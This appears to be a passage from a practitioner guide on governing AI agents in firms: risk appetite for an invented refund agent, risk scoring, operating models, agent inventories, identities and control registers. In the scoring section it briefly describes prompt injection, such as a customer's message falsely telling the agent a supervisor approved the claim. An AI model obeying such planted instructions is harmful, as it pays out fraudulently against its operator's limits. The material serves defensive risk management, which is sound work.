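If 1 percent of the 19,000 payments are mistaken, the retailer makes 190 mistakes a month. At $40 each, they cost $7,600, which is within the appetite of $10,000. At 2 percent, 380 mistakes cost $15,200, which exceeds the tolerance of $15,000. The cost reaches the appetite at an error rate of about 1.3 percent and the tolerance at just below 2 percent.

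That leaves little room, and the retailer may not know whether it is within its limit. A reviewer who checks 100 random payments would find no mistakes about 13 percent of the time even if the true rate were 2 percent. If the true rate were 1 percent, she would find two or more about a quarter of the time. A sample of 1,000 works much better, because she would expect about 10 mistakes at a rate of 1 percent and 20 at 2 percent. The board therefore commits the retailer to a certain amount of checking when it approves its two numbers, and someone should cost that work first.

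The calculation also assumes that mistaken refunds are the same size as other refunds, which is doubtful when some of the mistakes are frauds. A dishonest customer who knows about the cap will claim just under it. Even at an error rate of 1 percent, the 190 mistaken payments would cost nearly $38,000 if all were close to $200. The retailer should measure the money lost as well as the error rate, and review payments near the cap more often than others.

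### Scoring a proposed use

A new agent has no measured error rate, and a firm with 300 agents can't do this calculation for each one. Firms instead score a proposed use on a few factors that affect how likely a mistake is and how much harm it would do. The table shows examples from IMDA alongside the invented refund agent.

| Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions | Moderate, with at most $200 in each unreviewed payment |
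| Reversibility | Schedules a meeting | Sends an email to an outsider | Poor, because the retailer has to ask for the money back |
| Data access | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data | High, since it reads names, addresses and orders |
| Read or write permission | Reads a database | Changes the database | Reads orders and writes payments |
| Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself | High up to the cap |
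| Exposure to outside content | Reads pages that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web | Moderate, since it reads customers' messages |
| Complexity | Picks out action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle policy, or works with other agents that decide together | Moderate |

In IMDA's scheme, the first four rows mainly affect the harm and the last three mainly affect the likelihood. Contact with outside systems affects both. An agent that sends data out can leak it, and one that reads outside material is open to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in that material. For example, a customer could end a complaint with a sentence telling the agent that a supervisor has already approved the claim. IMDA recommends finding such openings by mapping every route that untrusted data can take through the system. For the refund agent, that is a very short route from the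 customer's message to the payment.

Giving an agent access to data is riskier if the agent has memory, because it may keep personal details from one conversation and disclose them to somebody else in a later one.

IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors. It also notes that ordinary software with fixed rules suits some tasks better than an agent, and a firm should consider that option before it scores any factors. For example, if a customer returns an unopened item within ten days and the warehouse has scanned it, the retailer can use fixed rules to pay the refund, which avoids the risk of an agent making a mistake.

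### How Dayos sorts its IT tickets

Dayos, the automation company whose agent handles IT tickets alongside its engineers, scored every type of ticket before launch. According to IMDA, the company asked how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step. It used the answers to put each type into one of three tiers.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
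|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60 percent | Password resets, access requests, status questions | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms, without an engineer |
| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30 percent | Updates to the chart of accounts, failed connections between systems | Check logs, find the probable cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve |
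| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10 percent | Releases of live software, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

In the first tier, the agent records how it classified each ticket and how confident it was, and a reviewer audits a selection of these records biweekly. Dayos says it may reconsider automating some of the third tier when better safeguards have been shown to work in real use.

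Dayos scored each type of ticket rather than the agent as a whole, which is the part of its approach most worth copying. A single score for the IT agent would have been too strict for status questions or too lax for security changes. The retailer similarly separates small refunds from large ones.

However, the first tier may contain more risk than the scores suggest. Dayos counts a password reset as fully reversible, which is true when an honest employee requests it. But an attacker who obtains a reset by posing as an employee can copy files before anyone notices, and a second reset won't undo the copying. Asking the user to confirm doesn't help, because the attacker gives the confirmation. Access requests may also be riskier than their tier implies, since granting access can amount to changing a permission, which belongs in the third tier. A firm that copies these tiers should consider what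 a dishonest person could do with each type of ticket, as well as what happens if the agent makes a mistake.

The firm also has to read the score for human review together with severity. If nobody can realistically check an action, that might be a reason to let the agent proceed, as with a status question, or to keep the agent away from it, as with a security change.

### The relevance threshold

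*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) describes the Agentic Risk and Capability framework, a method from GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency. The framework applies a cut-off to risk scores to decide which risks a team has to deal with. A team first lists what its system is made of and what it can do, such as searching the internet or running code. It then looks up the risks attached to each item in a shared register and scores each risk's impact and likelihood from 1 to 5.

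The organisation sets a minimum for each scale, and these minimums together form the relevance threshold. A risk that reaches both minimums is relevant, and the team must adopt or adapt the controls listed for it. The organisation applies its risk appetite by setting this threshold. A cautious organisation sets it lower and so has to manage more risks directly.

Khoo and colleagues apply the method to two hypothetical systems. One of them, Researcher, searches the web and writes reports on a topic the user chooses. It has 38 applicable risks, and its owner sets the threshold for relevance at 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. Prompt injection through a malicious website scores 4 for impact, because the harm can spread beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood, because attackers have already done it and need no special access. Both scores exceed the threshold, so the risk is relevant. Only 10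 of the 38 risks are relevant, and 17 controls are linked to them.

Vibe Coder builds simple web applications for people who can't program. It can run code, change files and manage systems, so more risks apply to it, 48 in all. Its owner is more cautious and sets the threshold at 3 for both impact and likelihood. Deleting files or database tables scores 4 for likelihood but only 3 for impact, because the applications go only to a test environment. Of the 48 risks, 25 are relevant.

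These figures illustrate the method but aren't evidence of how well it works. Khoo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet tested the framework empirically, and their numbers don't quite match their appendices. The register there lists only 46 risks, although 48 supposedly apply to Vibe Coder, and the detailed scoring of Researcher marks nine risks as relevant, not ten.

### Where the scores mislead

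The scores from 1 to 5 are ranked judgements. An impact of 4 is worse than an impact of 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 4 to 5 may be far larger than the step from 1 to 2. Different people will also score the same risk differently, and scores can vary even within one document. In the scoring of Researcher, the risk that missing records prevent an audit appears twice, with an impact of 1 in one row and 2 in the other. Both scores are below the threshold, so the difference has no effect there. But a difference between 2 and 3 would decide whether the team needed any controls, and the team doing the scoring usually wants to launch, which gives it a reason to choose the lower score.

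Requiring a minimum on each scale can also exclude rare but severe risks. Suppose the retailer believes an agent has a 1 in 200 chance each year of exposing its whole customer database, which would cost $20 million. That is an average of $100,000 a year. The agent also fails for an afternoon about four times a year, at $5,000 each time, or $20,000 a year. The retailer scores the leak 5 for impact and 1 for likelihood, and the outage 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood. With Researcher's threshold, the outage is relevant and the leak isn't, although the leak costs five times as much on average and could ruin the firm.

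The scoring of Researcher includes a milder case. The risk of using a compromised model gets 3 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, so it drops out. Its likelihood is scored low because the system uses verified models from trusted suppliers. But choosing a trusted supplier is itself a control, and the framework's register lists it as one for this risk. If the team drops the risk, people may not remember why the supplier mattered when someone proposes a cheaper model next year.

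Two changes would solve most of this. The organisation can treat any risk with an impact of 5 as relevant, however unlikely it seems. It can also score each risk twice, first without its controls and then with them, so that the record shows which controls a low score depends on.

Scoring is still worth doing. Khoo and colleagues argue that a detailed, individual assessment of every system isn't sustainable, and that is surely true for a firm with 300 agents. Scores are good enough to separate agents that need a quick look from those that need a week's work. Scoring also requires people to write down their reasons, which others can then challenge. For an agent that moves money, the firm should also estimate the loss in dollars, as the retailer did.

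### When every agent is within its limit and the firm isn't

Every agent can stay within its own limit while their combined losses exceed what the board will accept. Suppose the retailer runs five agents that can each give money to customers. The board will accept $30,000 a month in mistaken payments across all five, and each agent has a limit of $10,000. One month the refund agent loses $7,600 and the other four lose $7,000 each. All five owners report losses well within their limits, but the total is $35,600, which is $5,600 more than the board will accept.

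The simplest cause is that five allowances of $10,000 add up to $50,000, which is more than the board's total of $30,000. The finance director could keep to the total by giving the refund agent $10,000 and the other four agents $5,000 each. Those four would then be over their limits, and their owners would have to act. Alternatively, she could let the allowances add up to more than the total, on the grounds that the agents are unlikely to have bad months at the same time.

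That argument is much weaker for agents. If each agent has a bad month once in 20 months, independently of the others, all five will have one together about once in 3.2 million months. But if all five run on the same model, and changes to that model cause the bad months, they may well have them together about once in 20 months. The Financial Stability Board tells banks that, when setting limits, they should consider how risks in different business lines interact and compound. This clearly applies to agents that share a model.

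Hsu and colleagues argue that when a firm's staff build many agents on one shared platform, describing each agent is not enough to describe the whole. A fault in a shared tool or an access template could affect every agent at once without appearing in any of the descriptions. They propose that the platform itself have a limit, enforced by software, on what any agent built on it can do. This is still a proposal, but the reasoning applies to firms much smaller than the bank BNY, which reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its platform.

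At the retailer, all five agents pay through one payment system, so that is the natural place to count the total. It is also the only place where the retailer can see one customer collecting $195 from the refund agent, $150 from the goodwill assistant and $100 from an agent that matches competitors' prices. The customer has received $445, even though each payment is within the limit of the agent that made it.

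Permissions can add up in a similar way. For example, one agent may be able to read customers' addresses but not send anything outside the firm, while another can send emails but not see addresses. If the two can exchange messages, together they can email a customer's address to a stranger. Khoo and colleagues list such combinations among the risks that commonly remain after a team has applied its controls. A person who reviews one agent at a time is unlikely to find them, so someone has to review the agents together.

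### Harms that should not have a price

In its second sentence, the board said it didn't accept the disclosure of card details, and it gave no amount of money. Some harms shouldn't be given an amount. If the agent gives a woman's new address to a violent former partner, she might be killed, while the retailer might lose a few thousand dollars in compensation. Counting only the retailer's losses leaves out nearly all of the harm, which falls on someone who never agreed to the risk.

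Measuring only money can reward the wrong behaviour. If an agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who write in poor English, the retailer pays out less, so the agent looks like an improvement when judged by mistaken payments.

The Financial Stability Board asks firms to include risks that are hard to quantify, such as reputational damage and unethical conduct, in their risk appetite statements too, and to find some boundary or indicator for them. For the refund agent, the retailer could set a measurable limit on unfairness without estimating its financial cost, by comparing how often fluent and less fluent writers with similar claims get refunds and investigating when the gap reaches two percentage points.

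"Zero appetite" needs the same treatment, because writing it down doesn't reduce the probability to zero. The phrase means something if it leads to a decision. The retailer can decide to give the agent no access to card numbers, and to stop it after the first confirmed disclosure of any customer's address. If the board isn't willing to stop the agent at that point, it has some appetite for the risk and should say how much.

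Good results elsewhere shouldn't cancel out a harm of this kind. Under Hsu and colleagues' proposal, an agent that fails a minimum safety requirement doesn't qualify, however well it performs on average. A firm that refuses to put a price on a leak must still decide how much to spend on preventing one, because it could always spend more and has other uses for the money. It can decide by asking what a careful firm would do, rather than by comparing the harm with the profit from faster refunds.

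### Who may accept the risk that remains

IMDA says that organisations should decide whether they can accept the risk that remains, so the retailer must choose who decides. The product manager should be able to accept small risks, because otherwise every minor fault would go to the board. She should not accept large ones, because she has an interest in keeping the agent running. The retailer therefore bases the authority to accept a risk on the amount at stake.

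| Mistaken refunds in a month | What happens | Who may accept the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10,000 | The agent carries on | Product manager |
| $10,000 to $15,000 | The product manager explains the cause and proposes a remedy | Finance director and head of customer service together, for 30 days at most |
| $15,000 or more | The finance director lowers the cap or the product manager stops the agent | Nobody, unless the board changes the tolerance |

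The head of risk isn't in the last column because the risk function only challenges these decisions. The supplier isn't in it either. Nobody in the table can accept a breach of the law or waive a customer's rights. Each acceptance should include the person's name, the amount and the end date, after which the agent should automatically return to its earlier limits.

The retailer also needs enough staff to carry out the action in the last row. Suppose it lowers the cap to $100, and a fifth of the agent's 19,000 payments are above that. Staff then have 3,800 more requests to handle each month, which at six minutes each takes 380 hours, or the work of two or three people. If the retailer doesn't have those people, the finance director will be tempted to leave the cap where it is, and the tolerance will have little effect.

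### Changing a limit under pressure

There is pressure to loosen a limit once keeping to it hurts the business. At Christmas, the number of refund requests might double. With 38,000 payments, mistaken refunds would cost $15,200, which is over the tolerance even though the agent's error rate is still 1 percent. This is why the board should have written down that its amounts assumed 19,000 payments.

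COSO's *Risk Appetite* guidance says that appetite has to be flexible enough to adapt to changing conditions. The Financial Stability Board likewise allows a business line to have a higher limit, provided the firm as a whole stays within its appetite. The firm can do this by reducing risk elsewhere, moving unused allowance from another business line or increasing its capacity to absorb losses. For instance, the retailer could switch off the price-matching agent in December and give its allowance to refunds, and the board could raise the refund agent's tolerance to $20,000 for that month.

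How far the board can trust such a request depends heavily on when it is made. If the product manager asks in October, the board can compare the extra loss with the benefit of quick refunds during the busiest month, and it still has time to hire temporary staff if it says no. If she asks on 20 December, with losses already at $15,000 and thousands of customers waiting, the board has almost no choice. It will probably agree, and everyone will learn that the board raises the tolerance when the agent reaches it.

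Competitors are another source of pressure. If a rival starts paying refunds of up to $500 without review, the sales team will want the same. The Financial Stability Board accepts that firms may look at what others do, but says they shouldn't base their limits strictly on that comparison. The rival may have better fraud checks or more money to lose, or it may have made a mistake it hasn't discovered yet.

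Pay can also undermine a limit, though less visibly. Under the same principles, firms should link pay to their risk appetite. If the product manager earned a bonus for requests that the agent cleared without help, she would have more reason to raise the cap. The retailer could instead reduce her bonus when mistaken refunds exceed the appetite, but she would then have a reason to undercount them, so someone else should count them.

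## Choosing an operating model for approving and running agents

A few managers at the invented retailer can agree on an owner, a cap and a tolerance for the refund agent. They couldn't do that for 300 agents, and a firm with that many probably gets new proposals every week. Such a firm needs an operating model, which is the arrangement of teams, decision rights and procedures by which it approves, runs and retires agents. The main choice is how much to leave to a central team and how much to the business units that use the agents.

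### Three common arrangements

Under central approval, one team approves every agent and every significant change. The team needs reviewers who understand security, the law and each unit's work, and such people are scarce. A firm with only a few agents should probably start this way, because the reviewers soon learn what tends to go wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with international partners. It summarises the guidance as deploying agents in stages and limiting them to low-risk tasks. A central team can easily require both while there are few agents.

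Central approval becomes slow as agents multiply. If 300 agents each change four times a year and each review takes one person a day, there will be 1,200 reviews to do, but four reviewers who each work 220 days a year can complete only 880. After a year, 320 requests will be waiting, a new one will wait 80 working days, and many units will have stopped asking for approval.

When business units govern themselves, agents can start work within days. Each unit needs somebody who understands both agents and security, but in a small unit the role often falls to whoever is most enthusiastic. If a supplier later withdraws a model, the firm loses time asking every unit which of its agents use it. Nobody adds up losses across the units either. This arrangement suits a group of nearly separate companies with their own customers and systems, but other firms may have it without choosing it. The Cloud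 Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), an industry body's survey report commissioned by the AI security company Zenity, describes adoption as widespread and decentralised, with most organisations using several platforms.

The third arrangement is a shared platform. A central team sets the rules and runs the software that staff use to build agents and connect them to data, while the units own their agents. Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes how the company's IT department does this. Employees need no review to build an agent that only looks up information. Before a custom agent can go into the company-wide catalogue, it needs reviews of its security, privacy, accessibility and responsible use of AI, and of the environment where it was built. Microsoft sells the tools it describes and gives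 no figures on how many problems the reviews catch.

A shared platform needs engineers and money before the first agent benefits from it, but it then saves a lot of reviewing. If 70 percent of the 1,200 yearly changes fall within rules that the platform enforces, two reviewers can handle the remaining 360. The arrangement fails when units build agents elsewhere, or when the platform team takes months to connect a new data source and so creates a new queue. Units may also assume that anything the platform allows must be safe. Even so, this arrangement will usually be best for a firm with more than a few dozen agents.

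### One agent from request to retirement

The table follows the invented refund agent through its life under a shared platform.

| Step | Who decides | What record remains |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Head of customer service | Purpose, expected benefit, proposed owner, actions ruled out |
| Risk score | Head of risk, after challenging the product manager's own scores | A score and a reason for each factor |
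| Route | Central team, using published rules | The reviews this agent needs |
| Build | Product team chooses the tools; security lead grants access | Settings, test results, list of gaps |
| Release | Executives permit the use; finance director sets the cap; product manager accepts ownership | Signed decision, limits, residual risk |
| Monitoring | Product manager, who can stop the agent | Payment totals, mistakes, alerts, stops |
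| Review | Product manager, with a challenge from the head of risk | Decision to keep, change or retire the agent |
| Retirement | Head of customer service; security lead cancels access | End date, cancelled logins, location of old logs |

Turning down an agent costs least at the request step, before the firm has spent anything on building it. *AI-GRACE* (Cuneo, Chun and Khanna, 2026) proposes a method for assessing a single use of agents, in which the request should include a credible alternative, such as ordinary automation or a service that people provide. If nobody can explain why the agent is better than the alternative, the firm can stop there. Nobody has yet tested whether the method leads to better decisions, but asking for an alternative costs little to try.

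During the build, Cuneo and colleagues propose that the team label each capability the agent depends on as sufficient, partially sufficient, absent or not yet demonstrated. "Not yet demonstrated" is the most useful label. The retailer may have bought a tool for stopping agents, but it won't know the tool works until someone has used it to stop the refund agent. Each gap gets an owner and a note of what evidence would close it.

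The release can happen in stages. The consultancy Bain suggests testing the agent on artificial data, then running it alongside people, then piloting it with a small group. The retailer could spend two weeks on made-up claims and a month comparing the agent's proposals with its staff's decisions. It could then let the agent handle 2,000 of the 20,000 monthly requests. The signed decision should list separately anything the product manager hopes to add later, such as exchanges, so that nobody assumes it has already been approved.

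Firms tend to neglect retiring agents because nobody is waiting for it to happen. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, part of a technical standard for Australian government agencies, requires those agencies to shut down the agent's processes, decommission its data and memory, and remove or repurpose its tools and logs. The Digital Transformation Agency warns that retiring an agent late can leave access open and lead to unintended activity. The retailer should still keep a copy of the payment logs for as long as customers can dispute a refund.

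### How MSD matches the review to the agent

The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts agents into five levels of agency, and an agent's level determines its route to approval. According to IMDA, the levels reflect what the agent may do, what data it can draw on and how closely people oversee it. Agents at the lower levels go through a quick, light process, and those in the middle go through MSD's established AI impact assessment. At the higher levels, MSD also reviews how the agent fits with the company's other systems, and tests it where appropriate.

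MSD considers monitoring insufficient for the highest levels of agent autonomy. It is building software at its AI gateway, a central point in its AI systems, to enforce policy while agents run, and it won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. Firms are often tempted to grant the autonomy first and promise to add the control later.

IMDA's account doesn't cover how many agents are on each route, how long approval takes or whether the approved agents have caused fewer problems. As with risk scores, a team has a reason to seek too low a level for its agent. The central team can counter this by setting the level from the permissions the agent's login actually has. It should recheck the level whenever those permissions change, since one new permission can raise it.

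MSD's default of keeping each supplier's agents inside that supplier's products also reduces review work while the standards for connecting agents are still immature. An agent in the personnel software can answer questions about leave without the firm having to study how it behaves in the payroll system. If a team wants it to change payroll records held by another supplier, the firm can treat that as a request for a new agent. The default does not prevent harm inside a product, and personnel software contains plenty of sensitive data.

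The routes will have to suit varied work. MSD, for example, has announced that it will deploy Google's Gemini Enterprise in research and use AI to automate work in manufacturing and corporate functions.

### What the agent inventory records

The agent inventory lists every agent in use. Bain would also include agents in development or on trial, and would record each agent's permissions, autonomy, owner, lifecycle stage and permitted models. The refund agent's entry needs a little more information.

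| Field | Entry for the invented refund agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Pay valid refunds up to $200; pass larger ones to staff |
| Owner and deputy | The product manager and on-call service manager, by name |
| Status | In use |
| Permissions | Read orders; send refunds; edit delivery addresses until 31 December |
| Autonomy | Acts alone up to the cap |
| Limits | $200 per customer in 30 days without approval; $3,000 in any 60 minutes |
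| Model | Supplier, version and date of last change |
| Identity | Its own login, with the date the credentials expire |
| Connected agents | The fraud-checking agent |
| Dates | Last used; next review |

The firm will mostly need these fields when it has to act quickly. If a supplier reports a fault in a model, someone can, within minutes, list every agent that uses it. The login system can remove the delivery address permission on the end date recorded beside it.

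Inventories go out of date when people have to type everything in. The firm can copy permissions from the login system, dates of use from the logs and the names of current staff from personnel records, so owners only have to write the purpose and the reasons. Making registration unavoidable also helps. IMDA advises issuing all agent identities from one central system that tracks them, which means an agent without an entry can't get a login.

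Microsoft registers new agents from its professional developers and expects the agents to meet its rules within 14 days. It finds that agents tend to fall out of compliance when the rules, measures or deadlines change. When a central team changes a rule, it should therefore use the inventory to find the affected agents and tell their owners.

### Identity and permissions

An agent's own login doesn't reliably identify it if another program can use that login. IMDA wants other systems to be able to verify an agent's identity cryptographically, which in practice means that the agent's software uses a secret key to prove which agent it is. But in Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026*, a survey of security chiefs by a company that sells identity software, 21 percent of organisations used shared credentials or accounts with broad permissions for agents.

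Checking machine identities by hand is impractical because there are so many. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) cites a ratio of more than 80 machine identities to each human one in large organisations, counting ordinary automated accounts as well as agents. At that ratio, a firm with 1,000 employees would have over 80,000 machine identities.

One remedy is to give an agent access only while a task needs it. The refund agent could open a customer's order only while handling that customer's claim. An attacker who took control of the agent would see one order instead of the whole database. This adds complexity for the retailer, and refunds stop if the system that grants access fails.

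The rule that an agent gets no more access than its user applies to amounts of money too. Suppose the retailer's goodwill assistant can pay up to $150 and a junior store manager can approve up to $50. When she uses the assistant, its limit should be $50. A user's permissions are only the maximum an agent should get. An assistant that books meeting rooms for a finance director, for example, doesn't need her access to the payroll.

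The same limit must still apply when one agent passes work to another. IMDA says an agent's authority should generally not be transferable, but Kurtz and Krawiecka describe chains in which agents pass on credentials as well as instructions, often without cryptographic checks. If the goodwill assistant asks a payment agent to send the money, the payment agent should check the store manager's $50 limit as well as the assistant's $150 limit.

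### Unused and unregistered agents

Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves. A team's agent needs regular confirmation that somebody is still accountable for it. Such arrangements seem uncommon. The Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) reports that only 21 percent of 418 surveyed IT and security professionals had a formal process for retiring agents.

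A simple rule is to suspend an agent after 90 days without use, tell its owner, and delete it 90 days later if nobody objects. Suspension should come first because an agent that prepares the annual tax return is unused for eleven months of the year but still needed.

Agents that nobody registered are harder to deal with. In the same survey, 82 percent of respondents had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year and 68 percent were highly confident that they could see their agents, so at least half were in both groups. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Finding an unknown agent is also partly a good sign, because it suggests that the firm is looking for them.

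Unregistered agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripts (51 percent), followed by language model platforms (47 percent), then bought software with built-in automation and workflows that developers had made (40 percent each). A firm can search these places in ordinary ways:

- Compare the accounts in the login system with the inventory, and ask about any that work through the night.
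- Look for payments to model suppliers in bills and expense claims.
- Search the firm's code and network traffic for connections to those suppliers.
- Check whether bought software has new agent features switched on.
- Ask staff, and promise not to punish anyone who registers an agent within a month.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* recommends a repeatable method for handling unregistered agents. It warns against shutting down experiments, because the parts of an organisation that produce these agents also produce useful work. An agent that summarises public documents can keep running while its maker fills in the register entry. One that reads customer records should stop until it has an owner and the firm has reviewed its access. The firm should then ask why the team didn't register the agent. DataRobot's *Shadow agents* points out that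 the approved route has to be practical enough that teams don't need a way around it.

### Platform rules or committee review

Bain argues that most firms' controls on AI are documents and meetings, which can't keep up with hundreds of agents acting thousands of times a day. A rule built into the platform applies to every agent every time and, unlike a written policy, doesn't depend on someone remembering to check it. Bain sells services to firms making these changes, but it is clearly right on this point, because no committee could check 19,000 refunds a month against a $200 cap.

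Research on ordinary software gives the argument some support. DORA, a research programme on how teams deliver software, reports in *Streamlining change approval* that approval by a board or senior manager outside the team made delivery worse. It also found no evidence that more formal outside review was associated with fewer failed changes. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that good change management was strongly correlated with system availability, but that sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, was not. These are correlations from software teams, and a failed software change is usually easier to notice than an agent that treats some customers unfairly. The findings are evidence against having a committee review everything, but they don't show that a firm can do without a committee.

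A platform can enforce only the rules that people have written, and a mistake in a rule affects every agent on the platform. It can block payments above a $200 limit, but people have to decide whether a customer whose parcel came late deserves a refund. They also have to decide what a policy or law means, whether the firm should use an agent for a task at all, whether the firm may expose others to a risk for its own benefit, and which of two units to side with when both have a good case.

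Microsoft's Employee Self-Service Agent answers its staff's questions about IT, personnel matters and office facilities, and can access sensitive personal information. European works councils, which represent employees, had to review it against workplace standards. Platform settings could not have replaced that review, because the councils needed a say in how Microsoft would use employees' data.

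Bain also relies on people to interpret regulations and design limits. It would place a risk specialist in each priority team and have the risk function set minimum requirements early, instead of waiting to approve the finished agent. This should shorten the approval queue. But a specialist who has worked with a team for a year may come to share its enthusiasm, so the risk function still has to challenge the result.

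A committee should decide new questions, and the platform should apply its answers. Once the committee has given the same answer three times, the central team should turn it into a platform rule. If units keep asking for exceptions to a rule, the committee should review that rule. Most firms do not yet work this way. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, only 11 percent of respondents said their organisation automatically blocked an agent's action when it exceeded its scope, while 38 percent required human approval and 24 percent required a log entry.

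### A version for a small organisation

A company with 20 people has no risk function and can't build a platform. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) propose a minimum of 14 items for small and medium-sized companies, including an agent register, a business owner and a technical owner for each agent, a record of permissions, and a way to switch the agent off. A small firm can cover many of these in a one-page charter that states the agent's purpose, users, data sources, permitted and forbidden actions, owner, measures of success and shutdown procedure. The proposal draws on earlier studies, and Koch and Wellbrock haven't tested it in companies.

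Koch and Wellbrock also describe three kinds of agent that a firm can try in order. A "read-first" agent searches and drafts but can't change records. A "prepare-and-approve" agent fills in a record or writes an email for a person to confirm. A "standard-case" agent completes narrowly defined cases alone and passes everything else on. They advise against starting with hiring or pay decisions, large payments or legal commitments.

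Suppose a plumbing supplier with 20 staff uses three agents. The managing director approves each one and keeps a spreadsheet listing every agent with a link to its charter. The office manager is the business owner, and an outside IT contractor is the technical owner. Each agent has its own login. Once a month the office manager and the contractor spend an hour comparing the logins with the spreadsheet, removing unneeded permissions, and stopping one agent to check that they can. The office manager has to know how to stop an agent herself, because the contractor may be unavailable at weekends.

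### Signs that the model is failing

An operating model usually shows signs of trouble before an agent does serious harm, and a firm can count most of them.

- **Queues.** The longest wait matters more than the average, which many easy cases can pull down. If approval takes longer than building the agent, people will build first and ask later.
- **Unregistered agents.** Several from one unit suggest that its manager ignores the rules or that the approved route doesn't suit its work.
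- **Entries without a living owner.** A monthly comparison with personnel records will find owners who have died, left or moved to another job. A few gaps of several days are normal, but a rising number means that handovers aren't working.
- **Approvals without changes.** If the central team has approved 200 requests in a row without altering any, it may have stopped reading them, or it may be reviewing agents that need no review.
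- **Slow repairs.** Microsoft tracks the share of its agents that meet the rules and how long the others take to do so again. If the delay grows, the central team is probably changing rules faster than owners can follow them.

These numbers can mislead when a firm looks at them separately. A central team may answer every request within two days, but if it received only two requests last month and the finance department found ten new agents in the expense claims, the queue is short because people are deploying agents without asking for approval.

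## Building a control register labelled by family

The agent inventory lists a firm's agents and what each one may do, and the control register lists the measures that keep them within those limits. At the invented retailer, the register includes the refund agent's $200 cap, the review of larger refunds and the rule about who may raise the cap. Without a register, anyone checking what protects the retailer from false claims would have to ask four or five people, and one of them would probably describe a control that no longer works.

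### What an entry records

An entry needs enough detail for someone unfamiliar with the control to find it, test it and know whom to call if it fails. The table shows the retailer's full entry for the cap.

| Field | Entry for the invented retailer's cap |
|---|---|
| Identifier | A-1 |
| Risk addressed | Large false claims; large claims split into small ones |
| Family | Agent |
| Function | Prevention |
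| Agents covered | Refund agent |
| Owner | Payments engineering manager, by name |
| How it is enforced | Software rule: no more than $200 per customer in 30 days without a person's approval |
| What it depends on | Customer records that show when two claims come from the same person |
| Test and frequency | Try to send $201, then two payments of $195; monthly and after any change to the payment system |
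| Evidence | The payment system's log of the refused payments |
| Last result | Passed on 3 November |
| Exceptions and expiry | None |

Reid and colleagues point out that one control can address several kinds of failure, and that one kind of failure may need several controls. The retailer should therefore enter each control once and list every risk it addresses in the risk field.

The enforcement field works best with a short list of permitted answers: a software rule, a model's judgement, an instruction in a prompt, a person or a contract. The retailer can then quickly find every control that relies on an instruction, which it will want to do when a supplier replaces the model.

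Evidence means something another person can inspect, such as a log entry showing that a $201 payment was refused, rather than a note that "the team confirms the cap is working". Every exception, like every accepted risk, needs an end date.

The retailer's head of risk keeps the register, and each control's owner updates the entry for that control. Internal audit is not involved because it will later have to judge whether the register is accurate.

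### The three families

Governance controls set out who makes a decision and who is accountable for the result. One example is the board's decision that losses of $15,000 a month must lead to action. These controls fail when someone decides without the authority to, or when nobody decides.

Process controls are steps that people carry out around the agent, such as reviewing a change to its instructions. They fail when staff skip a step, rush it or don't have the information to do it properly.

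Agent controls are technical measures on the agent or its access, such as a filter on outgoing messages. They fail when the software has a fault, when someone changes a setting, or when the agent can reach the same result another way.

Some controls seem to belong to two families. For example, when a customer claims $900, software holds the payment and a person decides whether to release it. A workable rule is to label a control by the repair it would need if it failed. It is a governance control if someone with authority would have to make or enforce a decision, a process control if staff would have to work differently, and an agent control if an engineer would have to change software or access. A control that could need two different repairs should have two entries, so the retailer lists the software hold separately from the reviewer's decision.

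Under this rule, an instruction in the agent's prompt is an agent control, because repairing it means changing the agent. It is a weak control, so the enforcement field has to show that it is only an instruction.

The label helps the retailer notice when all the controls for a risk belong to one family. If every control against false claims were a setting in the payment system, replacing that system could remove them all at once. A monthly staff check of paid refunds would survive the replacement and would probably reveal that the other controls were missing. Relying on one family can be reasonable for a minor risk, but it should be a deliberate choice.

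The label also helps assign each control to someone who can maintain it. The finance director can decide what the cap should be, but she can't repair the payment system, and the payments engineers can't hire more reviewers. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on risks in AI agents. Fifteen described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One developer's agent depended on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that had built the tool didn't make fixing it a priority. If the register names the wrong owner for a control, repairs to that control stall in the same way.

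### How published schemes divide controls

The three families are a working choice. Published schemes divide controls in several other ways, and nobody has tested whether these three families lead to better registers.

Reid and colleagues sort controls by function. Prevention controls act before a failure happens, while recovery controls detect it and limit the damage. Assurance activities check whether the other controls work, and foundational controls, such as agent identities and logs, provide what the rest depend on. The retailer records these four types in the function field, next to the family. A risk might have controls from all three families that are all preventive, in which case nobody would notice a false claim after it had been paid.

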